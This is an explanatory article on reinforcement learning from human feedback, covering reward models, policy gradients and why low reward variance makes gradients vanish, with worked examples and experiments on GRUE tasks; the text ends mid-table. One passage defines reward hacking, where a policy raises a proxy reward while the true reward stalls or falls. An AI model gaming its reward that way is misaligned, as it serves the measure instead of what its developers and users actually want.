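# Reward variance, vanishing gradients and what makes a reward model an effective teacher

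## How a reward model trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a language model to human judgements that nobody knows how to write as a formula. People compare the language model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, on those comparisons to give any output a numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. Researchers usually grade a reward model by how often it ranks two outputs in the right order. Theoretical work begun in 2023 shows that the speed of training also depends on the reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the language model's own outputs.

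A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In doing so, it assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy.

### From demonstrations to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard three-step recipe, which OpenAI made famous with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In the first step, supervised finetuning, about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI wrote good answers to prompts, and the company trained its GPT-3 model on about 13,000 prompts with their answers. Training minimizes the average of $-\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to the demonstrated answer $y$ for the prompt $x$. This makes the demonstrated answers more probable.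 The finetuned model is the initial policy for reinforcement learning.

In the second step the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. Any two of them agreed only about 73% of the time, so the method has to live with noisy comparisons. Developers usually handle the noise with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person chooses one output over another depends only on the difference between two scores:

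$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%.

The reward model $r$ is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For a pair in which the labeler chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, its training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

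Adding the same constant to every score leaves this loss unchanged, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The InstructGPT team used this property to shift its scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Widening the gap between the scores of a correctly ordered pair does lower the loss. A gap of 0.02 gives a loss of 0.683, barely below the 0.693 of a coin toss, while a gap of 1 gives 0.313. The loss therefore favors wider gaps within the pairs in the dataset, but it doesn't directly constrain the gaps between outputs that the policy will sample later.

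### The objective

For the third step InstructGPT needed only prompts, about 31,000 of them, and no further human labels. The policy generates an output, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm updates the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective as

$$\phi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{S}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \Big],$$

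apart from their letter for the weight $\beta$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of training prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the initial policy. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the initial policy, and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and it equals zero when the two policies agree. Without the penalty the text loses coherence, as Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues observe in *Back to Basics* (2024).

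The reward model in the objective, $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$, is a proxy for the ground truth reward, $r_{\mathrm{G}}$, which people want to maximize but nobody can compute directly. Researchers who need a ground truth reward in an experiment use a strong reward model in its place. If training goes on long enough, the proxy reward can keep rising while the ground truth reward stalls or falls, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

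RLHF is now one stage among several in the training of a leading model. Lambert describes recipes in which a further stage of reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, for instance a check on whether a mathematical answer is correct, and in which developers often switch the KL penalty off. The algorithms are largely the same, and so is the way the policy produces its probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x, y_{<l})\big)_{y_l}, \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}}}.$$

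At each position $l$, the network $f_\theta$ takes in the prompt and the tokens so far and computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into positive probabilities that sum to one. The probability of the whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

### The policy gradient

Leave the KL penalty aside and take a single prompt. The expected reward is $V(x;\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$. The parameters enter only through the probabilities, and $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so

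$$\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \,\big].$$

The policy gradient is an average over outputs drawn from the policy. Each output contributes the change in the parameters that would make it more probable, weighted by its reward. Training consists of small steps along this gradient.

An algorithm may subtract from the reward any number $b$ that does not depend on the sampled output. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the one-line reason: the extra term is $b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$, because probabilities always sum to one. Such a number is a baseline. The natural choice is the expected reward itself, and what remains after the subtraction is the advantage:

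$$A(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x;\theta), \qquad \nabla_\theta V(x;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \,\big].$$

Training makes outputs more probable if they score above the policy's average and less probable if they score below it. If every output the policy can produce gets the same score, the advantages and the gradient are all zero, whether the outputs are all excellent or all terrible.

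Nobody can compute $V(x;\theta)$ exactly, since the number of possible outputs is astronomical, and the main algorithms differ in how they estimate it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come. It also clips the objective, so that a batch of samples gives no incentive to move an action's probability more than, say, 20% from where it stood when the policy drew the sample. In RLHF the value function is typically about as large as the policy, which is expensive. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to RLHF, does without it. The algorithm samples $k$ outputs for the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other $k-1$ as each one's baseline:

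$$\hat{A}_i = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r(x,y_j).$$

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), using groups of 64 outputs per question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Before that division, its advantage is the RLOO advantage times $(k-1)/k$, where $k$ is the group size. All three algorithms use estimates of the difference between an output's reward and the policy's average reward.

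### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin and colleagues define the accuracy of a reward model on a prompt $x$ as the probability that it orders a pair of outputs as the ground truth reward does. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that supplies the pairs,

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r_{\mathrm{RM}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y')) = \mathrm{sign}(r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y'))\big]\Big].$$

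The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two signs match and 0 otherwise, so a gap of 0.001 counts as much as a gap of 1. Accuracy also depends on the choice of $\mathcal{D}$. Benchmarks use a fixed collection of outputs, most of which come from other models (off-policy outputs). During training, the reward model scores only outputs that the current policy has just sampled (on-policy outputs). A reward model can rank off-policy outputs accurately but on-policy outputs poorly.

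The reward variance that a reward model induces for a policy and a prompt is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y')]\big)^2\Big].$$

This is the expected squared advantage. It is also a statement about pairs. Draw two outputs $y$ and $y'$ independently from the policy and expand the square of the difference in their rewards: the expectation comes to $2\,\mathbb{E}[r^2] - 2\,(\mathbb{E}[r])^2$, which is twice the variance. Hence

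$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Accuracy depends on the sign of the difference between two rewards, and reward variance on its size.

In an invented example, the prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue to a six-year-old, and the policy can produce three outputs. Output A is correct and simple, B is correct but full of jargon, and C is wrong. The ground truth reward ranks them in that order. Two reward models, Wide and Narrow, score them as follows.

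| Output | Probability under the policy | Wide: reward | Wide: advantage | Narrow: reward | Narrow: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.022 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.3 | −1 | −0.9 | 0.48 | −0.018 |

There are three pairs, and both reward models order all three correctly, so each has an accuracy of 1. The expected reward is −0.1 under Wide and 0.498 under Narrow, which gives the advantages in the table. For Wide the reward variance is

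$$0.2 \times 1.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.49.$$

The pairwise formula gives the same variance. Two independent draws give A and B with probability 0.2, A and C with probability 0.12, and B and C with probability 0.3, and half of $0.2\times 1 + 0.12\times 4 + 0.3\times 1$ is 0.49. For Narrow, the same calculation gives 0.000196, which is 2,500 times smaller. Narrow's advantages are a fiftieth the size of Wide's, and so is its policy gradient. With the same learning rate and plain gradient ascent, the first step under Narrow is in exactly the same direction as the first step under Wide, but a fiftieth as long.

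Multiplying Narrow's scores by 50 would work perfectly in this example, because multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the reward variance by $c^2$. For this reason, Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But this scaling uses one multiplier for the whole reward model, across all prompts and outputs. Suppose Narrow also gives −1 to gibberish, which this policy practically never writes. Narrow's scores then already cover a wide range, and normalising them over a broad sample of text would leave the scores of A, B and C almost as close together as before.

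Low reward variance can also come from the policy. If Wide's scores stay the same but the policy writes B 98% of the time and A and C 1% each, Wide is just as accurate, but its reward variance drops from 0.49 to 0.02 because two draws will nearly always both be B. Reward variance therefore depends on the reward model, the policy and the prompt, and can't be calculated from the reward model alone.

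### The variance that reinforcement learning usually fights

Readers who know some reinforcement learning may be surprised that reward variance is desirable, because the field has spent decades trying to reduce a different kind, the variance of gradient estimates. An algorithm estimates the policy gradient from a small sample of outputs, so the estimate varies from sample to sample. Baselines are used to reduce this noise. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter showed in 2004 that the choice of baseline can strongly affect the variance of the estimates.

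Narrow shows how much the two quantities can differ. Without a baseline, the weight on a sampled output is 0.52, 0.50 or 0.48, so every sampled output gets a push of nearly the same strength. The gradient is very small and its estimate is very noisy, so it takes a great many samples for the pushes to cancel enough to show A's slightly higher reward than C's. Subtracting the expected reward changes the weights to 0.022, 0.002 and −0.018, which removes most of the noise. The expected gradient and the reward variance stay the same, since subtracting the same number from every reward does not change the differences between them. If all the rewards are equal, an exact baseline makes every gradient estimate exactly zero, so the estimates have no noise but the policy learns nothing from them.

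Some evidence suggests that noise is the lesser worry when the policy starts from a pretrained language model. Ahmadian and colleagues trained policies based on Llama-7B with PPO and varied a setting that makes gradient estimates less noisy but more biased. The more noise they removed this way, the lower the reward, and the noisiest, unbiased setting did best. They attribute this to the pretrained model putting most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, which keeps the estimates fairly stable. That concentration could also hurt training by lowering reward variance if the few likely outputs score alike.

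No baseline can fix low reward variance. Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) that as the reward variance for a prompt shrinks towards zero, so does the prompt's gradient, even when the policy is far from optimal. Yet an accuracy benchmark built from A, B and C would give Wide and Narrow the same top score. This raises the question of whether a reward model trains a policy well by ranking outputs correctly or by giving clearly different rewards to the outputs that this particular policy is likely to write.

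## From softmax plateaus to the vanishing-gradient theorem of 2023

Several years before Razin and colleagues traced the problem to reward variance, researchers knew that softmax policies can get stuck. Between 2019 and early 2021, several groups studied policy gradient on problems small enough to compute the gradient exactly. Training still stalled, so noisy gradient estimates could not be the cause.

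### Stalls with exact gradients

The simplest of these problems has a single prompt and a short list of outputs, each with a fixed reward and its own logit. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) ran gradient ascent on three outputs with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. They compared two initial policies that both chose the worst output 94% of the time. One policy chose the best output 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, and it was close to optimal after 100 steps. The other policy, which had those two probabilities swapped, moved to the second-best output and took more than 7,000 steps to get away from it.

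Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) give the general reason in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. Any nearly deterministic softmax policy has a gradient close to zero, even if it has settled on the wrong output. They proved that gradient ascent still reaches the optimum eventually, but did not bound how long this takes. Mei and colleagues proved that if the policy starts out uniform over $K$ outputs, its expected reward after $t$ steps is within $5K^2/t$ of the best possible. This bound is useful for three outputs, but far too large to be useful when $K$ is the number of possible texts.

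The slowdown is clear when the best output changes during training. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulated guessing game in which the opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails from then on. The learner could guess heads, guess tails, or forfeit the round. By the switch, its policy had nearly stopped guessing tails, and it returned to tails very slowly. Its shortfall against the best fixed guess grew in proportion to the length of the game, while that of the classic algorithm Hedge stayed constant. The softmax gradient changes an output's logit in proportion to the output's current probability, so an output that the policy has almost abandoned recovers slowly. Hedge's update doesn't have this factor.

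Convergence can be extremely slow in the worst case. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a decision problem with at most three actions at each point. The number of steps softmax policy gradient needs to converge on this problem grows faster than exponentially with the horizon (roughly, how many future decisions matter), even with exact gradients and a uniform initial policy.

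These results seemed to have little relevance to language models. The construction by Li and colleagues needs a long chain of decisions, whereas the usual analysis of RLHF treats the whole output as one decision with one score. Razin and colleagues also point out that language models are rarely close to deterministic. Even if a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step, it will produce the 100-token answer made up of those tokens only about once in 38,000 attempts.

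A gradient can also vanish when the policy is far from deterministic, as an example from Mei and colleagues shows. Three outputs have rewards of 5, 4 and 4, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.002, 0.498 and 0.5. The policy splits almost evenly between the two common outputs, and its expected reward is almost a full point below the maximum, yet the norm of its gradient is only 0.0024. Mei and colleagues used the example to show that any lower bound on the gradient norm must depend on the probability of the best output. Two outputs sampled from this policy will almost always have the same reward, as they would under a near-deterministic policy.

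### Probability times advantage

The connection to reward variance takes only a few lines when each output $y$ has its own logit $\theta_y$. Researchers call this a tabular policy. For a single prompt, write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of an output and $A(y)$ for its advantage. Raising $\theta_y$ makes $y$ more probable at the expense of everything else:

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y')}{\partial \theta_y} = \mathbb{1}[y'=y] - \pi(y).$$

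Putting this into the policy gradient gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')A(y')\big(\mathbb{1}[y'=y]-\pi(y)\big) = \pi(y)A(y),$$

because the advantages average to zero. Each component of the gradient is the output's probability times its advantage. An output affects training only if the policy produces it reasonably often and its reward differs from the average.

The squared norm of the gradient is therefore

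$$\|\nabla V\|^2 = \sum_y \pi(y)^2A(y)^2 \;\le\; \max_y \pi(y)\cdot\sum_y \pi(y)A(y)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)].$$

The gradient norm is never larger than the standard deviation of the reward. The older results about near-deterministic policies follow as a special case. If one output has a probability of 0.99 and all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the reward variance can't exceed 0.04.

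Suppose the policy has just two outputs, a good one with reward 1 and probability $p$, and a bad one with reward 0. The advantages are $1-p$ and $-p$, so the two components of the gradient are $p(1-p)$ and $-p(1-p)$, and the norm is $\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ the norm is 0.354. At $p = 0.01$ it is 0.014, about 25 times smaller, although the policy has more to learn. Under gradient flow the expected reward rises at a rate equal to the squared norm, so at $p = 0.01$ it rises about 640 times more slowly. The gradient is just as small at $p = 0.99$, but there the policy has almost nothing left to gain.

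The bound works in one direction only. Low reward variance forces a small gradient, but high reward variance does not guarantee a large one. Take $N$ equally likely outputs, half with reward 1 and half with reward −1. The expected reward is 0, every advantage is 1 or −1, and the reward variance is 1, the highest possible for rewards in this range. Yet each component of the gradient has size $1/N$, so the norm is

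$$\sqrt{N\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With a million outputs, the gradient norm is 0.001. The preference is clear, but the policy has to learn it separately for each of the million logits.

A real language model shares its parameters across outputs, which can change the gradient substantially. At the opposite extreme, suppose the policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives output $y$ the logit $\theta\, r(y)$. Then the derivative of $\log\pi(y)$ is $A(y)$, and the derivative of the expected reward is $\mathbb{E}[A(y)^2]$, the reward variance. In the example with a million outputs, this derivative equals 1 because the single parameter raises the probability of all the good outputs together. How much a policy can benefit from its reward variance therefore depends on whether its parameters can separate high-reward outputs from low-reward ones as groups. Neither extreme describes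 a neural network, which is one reason to be careful about inferring training speed directly from reward variance.

### When the rate of improvement equals the variance

For one algorithm the relation is exact. The natural policy gradient measures the length of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change instead of how much its parameters change. To do this, it multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix,

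$$F = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)^\top\big].$$

In the tabular case $F = \mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$, and the ordinary gradient is $F$ times the vector of rewards. The inverse cancels $F$, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows, so each logit simply grows at the rate of its output's reward. Adding a constant to all logits leaves a softmax unchanged, so the advantage can take the reward's place. In continuous time,

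$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt}=A(y), \qquad \frac{d\pi(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)A(y), \qquad \frac{dV}{dt}=\sum_y r(y)\,\pi(y)A(y)=\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)].$$

The expected reward rises at a rate equal to the reward variance. The logit updates no longer include the factor $\pi(y)$ that slowed the learner in the guessing game.

Biologists know the middle equation as the replicator equation, where $\pi(y)$ is the share of a population with some trait and the reward is that trait's fitness. In 1930 Ronald Fisher stated that a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Baez (2021) explains that the plain version of this claim holds only under very restrictive conditions. Policy gradient meets them because a reward model's scores don't change while the policy trains.

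With shared parameters, the equality becomes an upper limit. Agarwal and colleagues show that the natural gradient solves a regression problem. It is the vector $w$ that brings $w^\top\nabla\log\pi(y)$ closest to the advantage, in mean squared error over the policy's own outputs. The expected reward then rises at a rate equal to the part of the reward variance that this regression explains. The regression explains all of the variance if the policy can adjust every output separately, and less if the policy is more rigid. If an algorithm also gives outputs unequal weights, the expected reward can fall. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) gives an example in which this happens to a restricted policy under an exact natural update.

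The natural gradient matters here because it underlies PPO, as Li and colleagues note. It also helps separate two things that can slow training. The factor $\pi(y)$ appears in the ordinary softmax gradient but not in the natural gradient, while low reward variance limits both.

### The theorem of 2023

Razin and colleagues extended the bound from tabular policies to language models that write one token at a time. Assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 (any bounded range would do) and that outputs have $L$ tokens. Their Theorem 1 is

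$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\cdot \mathrm{STD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}.$$

The left side is the size of the gradient for a single prompt $x$. STD is the reward's standard deviation, the square root of the reward variance. The factor $\gamma(x;\theta)$ measures how sensitive the network is. It is the most that a parameter change of length 1 can move the vector of logits, to first order, across all positions and all possible preceding tokens. The expected reward does not appear on the right side.

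The proof starts by writing out the gradient token by token:

$$\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta) = \sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\sum_{l=1}^{L}J_l^\top\big(e_{y_l}-\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<l})\big).$$

Here $J_l$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits at position $l$, and $e_{y_l}$ is a vector with a 1 for the token the policy chose and 0s elsewhere. The difference in brackets comes from the softmax and has norm at most 2.

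The next step is to pick a threshold $c$, call an output an outlier if its reward is more than $c$ away from the expected reward, and replace the reward of every outlier with the expected reward. This splits the gradient into the gradient for the modified rewards and a correction for the outliers.

The correction is small because outliers are rare. Chebyshev's inequality bounds their total probability by $\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$. The replacement changes an outlier's reward by at most 2, and the sum over tokens has norm at most $2L\gamma$, so the correction is at most $4L\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$.

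The remaining part is small because the modified rewards are all within $c$ of the expected reward. At each position, the signal for a token's logit is the token's probability times its advantage, as in the tabular formula. The advantage here is the expected modified reward if the policy chooses this token minus the expected modified reward before it chooses. Both expectations lie within $c$ of the expected reward, so the advantage is at most $2c$ in absolute value. Since the token probabilities sum to one, the vector of signals at that position has norm at most $2c$. Over $L$ positions, this part of the gradient has norm at most $2L\gamma c$.

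Adding the two parts gives

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 4L\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{STD}^2}{c^2} + 2L\gamma\, c.$$

Lowering the threshold $c$ makes more outputs count as outliers, while raising it leaves larger differences among the rest. Setting $c = \mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$ makes both terms proportional to $\mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$, and their coefficients, 4 and 2, add up to the constant 6.

How strong is this bound? Without any knowledge of the reward variance, the gradient can't exceed $2L\gamma$, because no reward is larger than 1 in size. Theorem 1 improves on that only when the standard deviation is below about 0.19. At 0.01 it brings the limit down to 14% of the trivial one. The power of 2/3 comes from the split into outliers and the rest, and a more direct argument avoids it. Use the advantage in place of the reward, which leaves the gradient unchanged, and bound the size of each term:

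$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \le \mathbb{E}\big[|A(x,y)|\cdot\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|\big] \le 2L\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[|A(x,y)|\big] \le 2L\gamma\cdot\mathrm{STD}.$$

At a standard deviation of 0.01, this limit is 1% of the trivial one. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds and, if anything, is understated. Both versions are only upper limits, and $L\gamma$ can be very large for a big network, so neither predicts the actual size of a gradient. They are most useful for comparing prompts under the same policy.

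Supervised finetuning avoids this weakness because its gradient for a demonstrated answer depends on the difference between the demonstration and the policy's prediction, not on the reward. This difference is large when the policy gives the right answer a tiny probability.

### PPO, Adam and the learning rate

Because of its clipped objective, PPO does not follow the gradient of the expected reward exactly. It takes several steps on outputs from a frozen copy of the policy, with parameters $\bar\theta$, before it refreshes the copy. Razin and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that this makes little difference as long as the policy stays near the copy:

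$$\|\nabla_\theta V_{\mathrm{PPO}}(x;\theta)-\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le \frac{12L\gamma(x;\theta)}{\delta}\cdot \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of outputs, and $\delta$ is the clipping range, often 0.2. The two gradients differ only through the outputs that PPO clips, whose probability ratio between the two policies falls outside $[1-\delta, 1+\delta]$, and these are rare when the policies are close. Right after PPO refreshes the copy, the distance is zero and the gradients are identical, so a prompt with low reward variance has a vanishing gradient under PPO too. With $\delta=0.2$, the bound becomes uninformative once the distance passes a few percent, so it covers the early steps of each round better than the late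 ones.

Adam, the standard optimizer, keeps steps a reasonable size even when the gradient is small, but it doesn't fix the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. If one prompt in the batch contributes a gradient of size 1 and another a gradient of size 0.001, the second still has a thousandth of the influence of the first after rescaling. A higher learning rate likewise makes the total step longer without changing each prompt's relative influence. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, Razin and colleagues got an average training reward of 0.101 at the default learning rate. Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher gave 0.012, 0.053 and 0.039.

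This argument concerns the relative sizes of different prompts' gradients within a batch. If every prompt had an equally tiny gradient, Adam could restore the step size, though it would amplify the noise in the gradient estimates along with the signal. GRPO, by contrast, changes how much each prompt counts because it divides by each group's standard deviation.

### Close rewards and rare outputs

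Reward variance can be low because of the reward model or because of the policy, as the example of Wide and Narrow showed, and the variance alone is not enough to tell which. With two outputs whose rewards differ by $g$, and a probability $p$ for the better one, the reward variance is $p(1-p)g^2$. This is small if the rewards are close together or if the better output is rare. The table compares one case of each kind, chosen to have the same variance. Its times come from gradient flow in the tabular model, where the gap between the two logits grows at a rate of $2p(1-p)g$ under the ordinary policy gradient and $g$ under the natural one.

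| | Close rewards | Rare good output |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.52 and 0.50 | 1 and 0 |
| Probability of the better output | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Reward variance | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Gradient norm | 0.0071 | 0.00014 |
| Time until the better output has probability 0.9, ordinary gradient | 332 | 5,015 |
| Time until the better output has probability 0.9, natural gradient | 110 | 11 |

The ordinary gradient is 50 times smaller when the good output is rare than when the rewards are close together, even though the reward variance is the same. This gradient includes the factor $\pi(y)$, so rarity shrinks it twice, once through the variance and again through that factor. With the natural gradient, both cases start improving at the same rate, but the rare case then becomes the faster one. Its variance rises as the good output becomes more common, whereas the variance in the other case starts at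 its peak and only falls.

The two cases also need different remedies. Rescaling the rewards fixes the case where the rewards are close together, as it did for Narrow. In the other case, bigger rewards do little for an algorithm that almost never samples the good output. A group of 64 outputs would include it only 0.6% of the time, and in the remaining groups all the rewards would be equal. Making the good output more likely before reinforcement learning begins does help.

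The 2023 paper mostly concerns cases where the model rarely produces better outputs. Razin and colleagues expected vanishing gradients when developers want to reverse an existing behavior or when a task differs from the pretraining text, because the model may then give almost all its probability to outputs that are about equally bad. Reward models that give outputs similar scores became central to the theory in 2025.

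### How long a stall lasts

A small gradient means slow progress now, but it doesn't settle how long training will take. Razin and colleagues answered that question for a simple setting, a linear softmax classifier. It has $K$ possible labels and $N$ training inputs that are orthogonal to one another and have length 1, so learning about one input doesn't affect the others. The correct label has a reward of 1 and all other labels −1. They looked at an input that the initial model gets wrong, with the wrong labels all equally probable, and measured the time under gradient flow until the correct label is at least as probable as any other. With STD for the initial standard deviation of the reward, reinforcement finetuning takes at least

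$$t_{\mathrm{RFT}} \ge \frac{2N(K-1)}{K}\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{STD}^2}-1-\frac{K-1}{4}\right),$$

whereas supervised finetuning takes less than

$$t_{\mathrm{SFT}} < \frac{N}{K}+\frac{N(K-1)}{K}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{4}{(K-1)\,\mathrm{STD}^2}\right).$$

As the standard deviation shrinks, the time reinforcement finetuning takes grows like $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, while the time supervised finetuning takes grows only like $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$. For one input and two labels, the times can be calculated exactly. If the correct label starts with a probability of 0.01, reinforcement finetuning takes 27 units of time and supervised finetuning takes 2.8. If it starts at 0.0001, they take about 2,500 and 5.1. Reinforcement finetuning takes longer because it closes the gap between the two logits more slowly at the start of training, at a rate of 0.04 in the 0.01 case, compared with almost 2 under supervised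 finetuning.

Supervised finetuning is faster partly because it is given the correct label. But the natural policy gradient uses only the rewards, and it would need just 2.3 and 4.6 units of time in the same two cases, so much of the separation comes from the factor $\pi(y)$ in the ordinary softmax gradient. All of these times assume exact gradients. An algorithm that works from samples would first have to sample the correct label, which takes 10,000 attempts on average when its probability is 0.0001. The theorem also fixes the rewards at 1 and −1, so it covers rare good outputs but doesn't address rewards that are close together.

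A healthy reward variance at the start does not guarantee fast training either. The two initial policies that Mei and colleagues compared have reward variances of 0.044 and 0.038, yet one needed about 100 steps and the other more than 7,000. The slower policy lost its reward variance as it drifted toward the output with a reward of 0.9. This attraction to middling outputs also matters for errors in reward models. A neural network could in principle start with a tiny gradient that grows quickly, and Theorem 1 does not rule this out. Razin and colleagues ruled it out in 2025 by proving that when reward variance is low, the higher derivatives vanish along with the gradient.

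## First evidence that low reward variance stalls finetuning

The 2023 theorem bounds the gradient for a prompt with low reward variance, but it doesn't show how common such prompts are or how much they slow training in practice. Razin and colleagues studied both questions in the same paper, using language models that were small even for 2023.

### Seven text-generation tasks

Razin and colleagues ran their experiments on the seven tasks of GRUE (General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation), a benchmark that Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues introduced in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022). They used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to continue film reviews and conversations, and T5-base (220 million) for the other five tasks. For each task they finetuned the pretrained model separately with PPO and with supervised finetuning on reference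 answers. In six tasks the reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference text. In the seventh, IMDB, a learned classifier scored how positive the continuation of a film review was.

Reward variance was measured by sampling ten outputs per prompt from the pretrained model for 5,000 training prompts. NarrativeQA and ToTTo contained many prompts where all the outputs received almost the same low reward, and CommonGen had a noticeable number. On IMDB, nearly every prompt had either widely spread rewards or a high average reward.

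The difference comes from the model's outputs. A ToTTo prompt is a Wikipedia table that the model should describe in one sentence, and a NarrativeQA prompt is a question joined to part of a story. The pretrained model often just continued the prompt, so its outputs were all about equally useless.

The table gives the average training reward before and after each kind of finetuning. The last two columns give the correlation, across prompts, between the initial standard deviation of the reward and the size of the change in average reward.

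| Dataset and task | Before | After PPO | After supervised finetuning | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA, questions about stories | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| ToTTo, describing tables | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| CommonGen, sentences from given words | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| IWSLT 2017, translation | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
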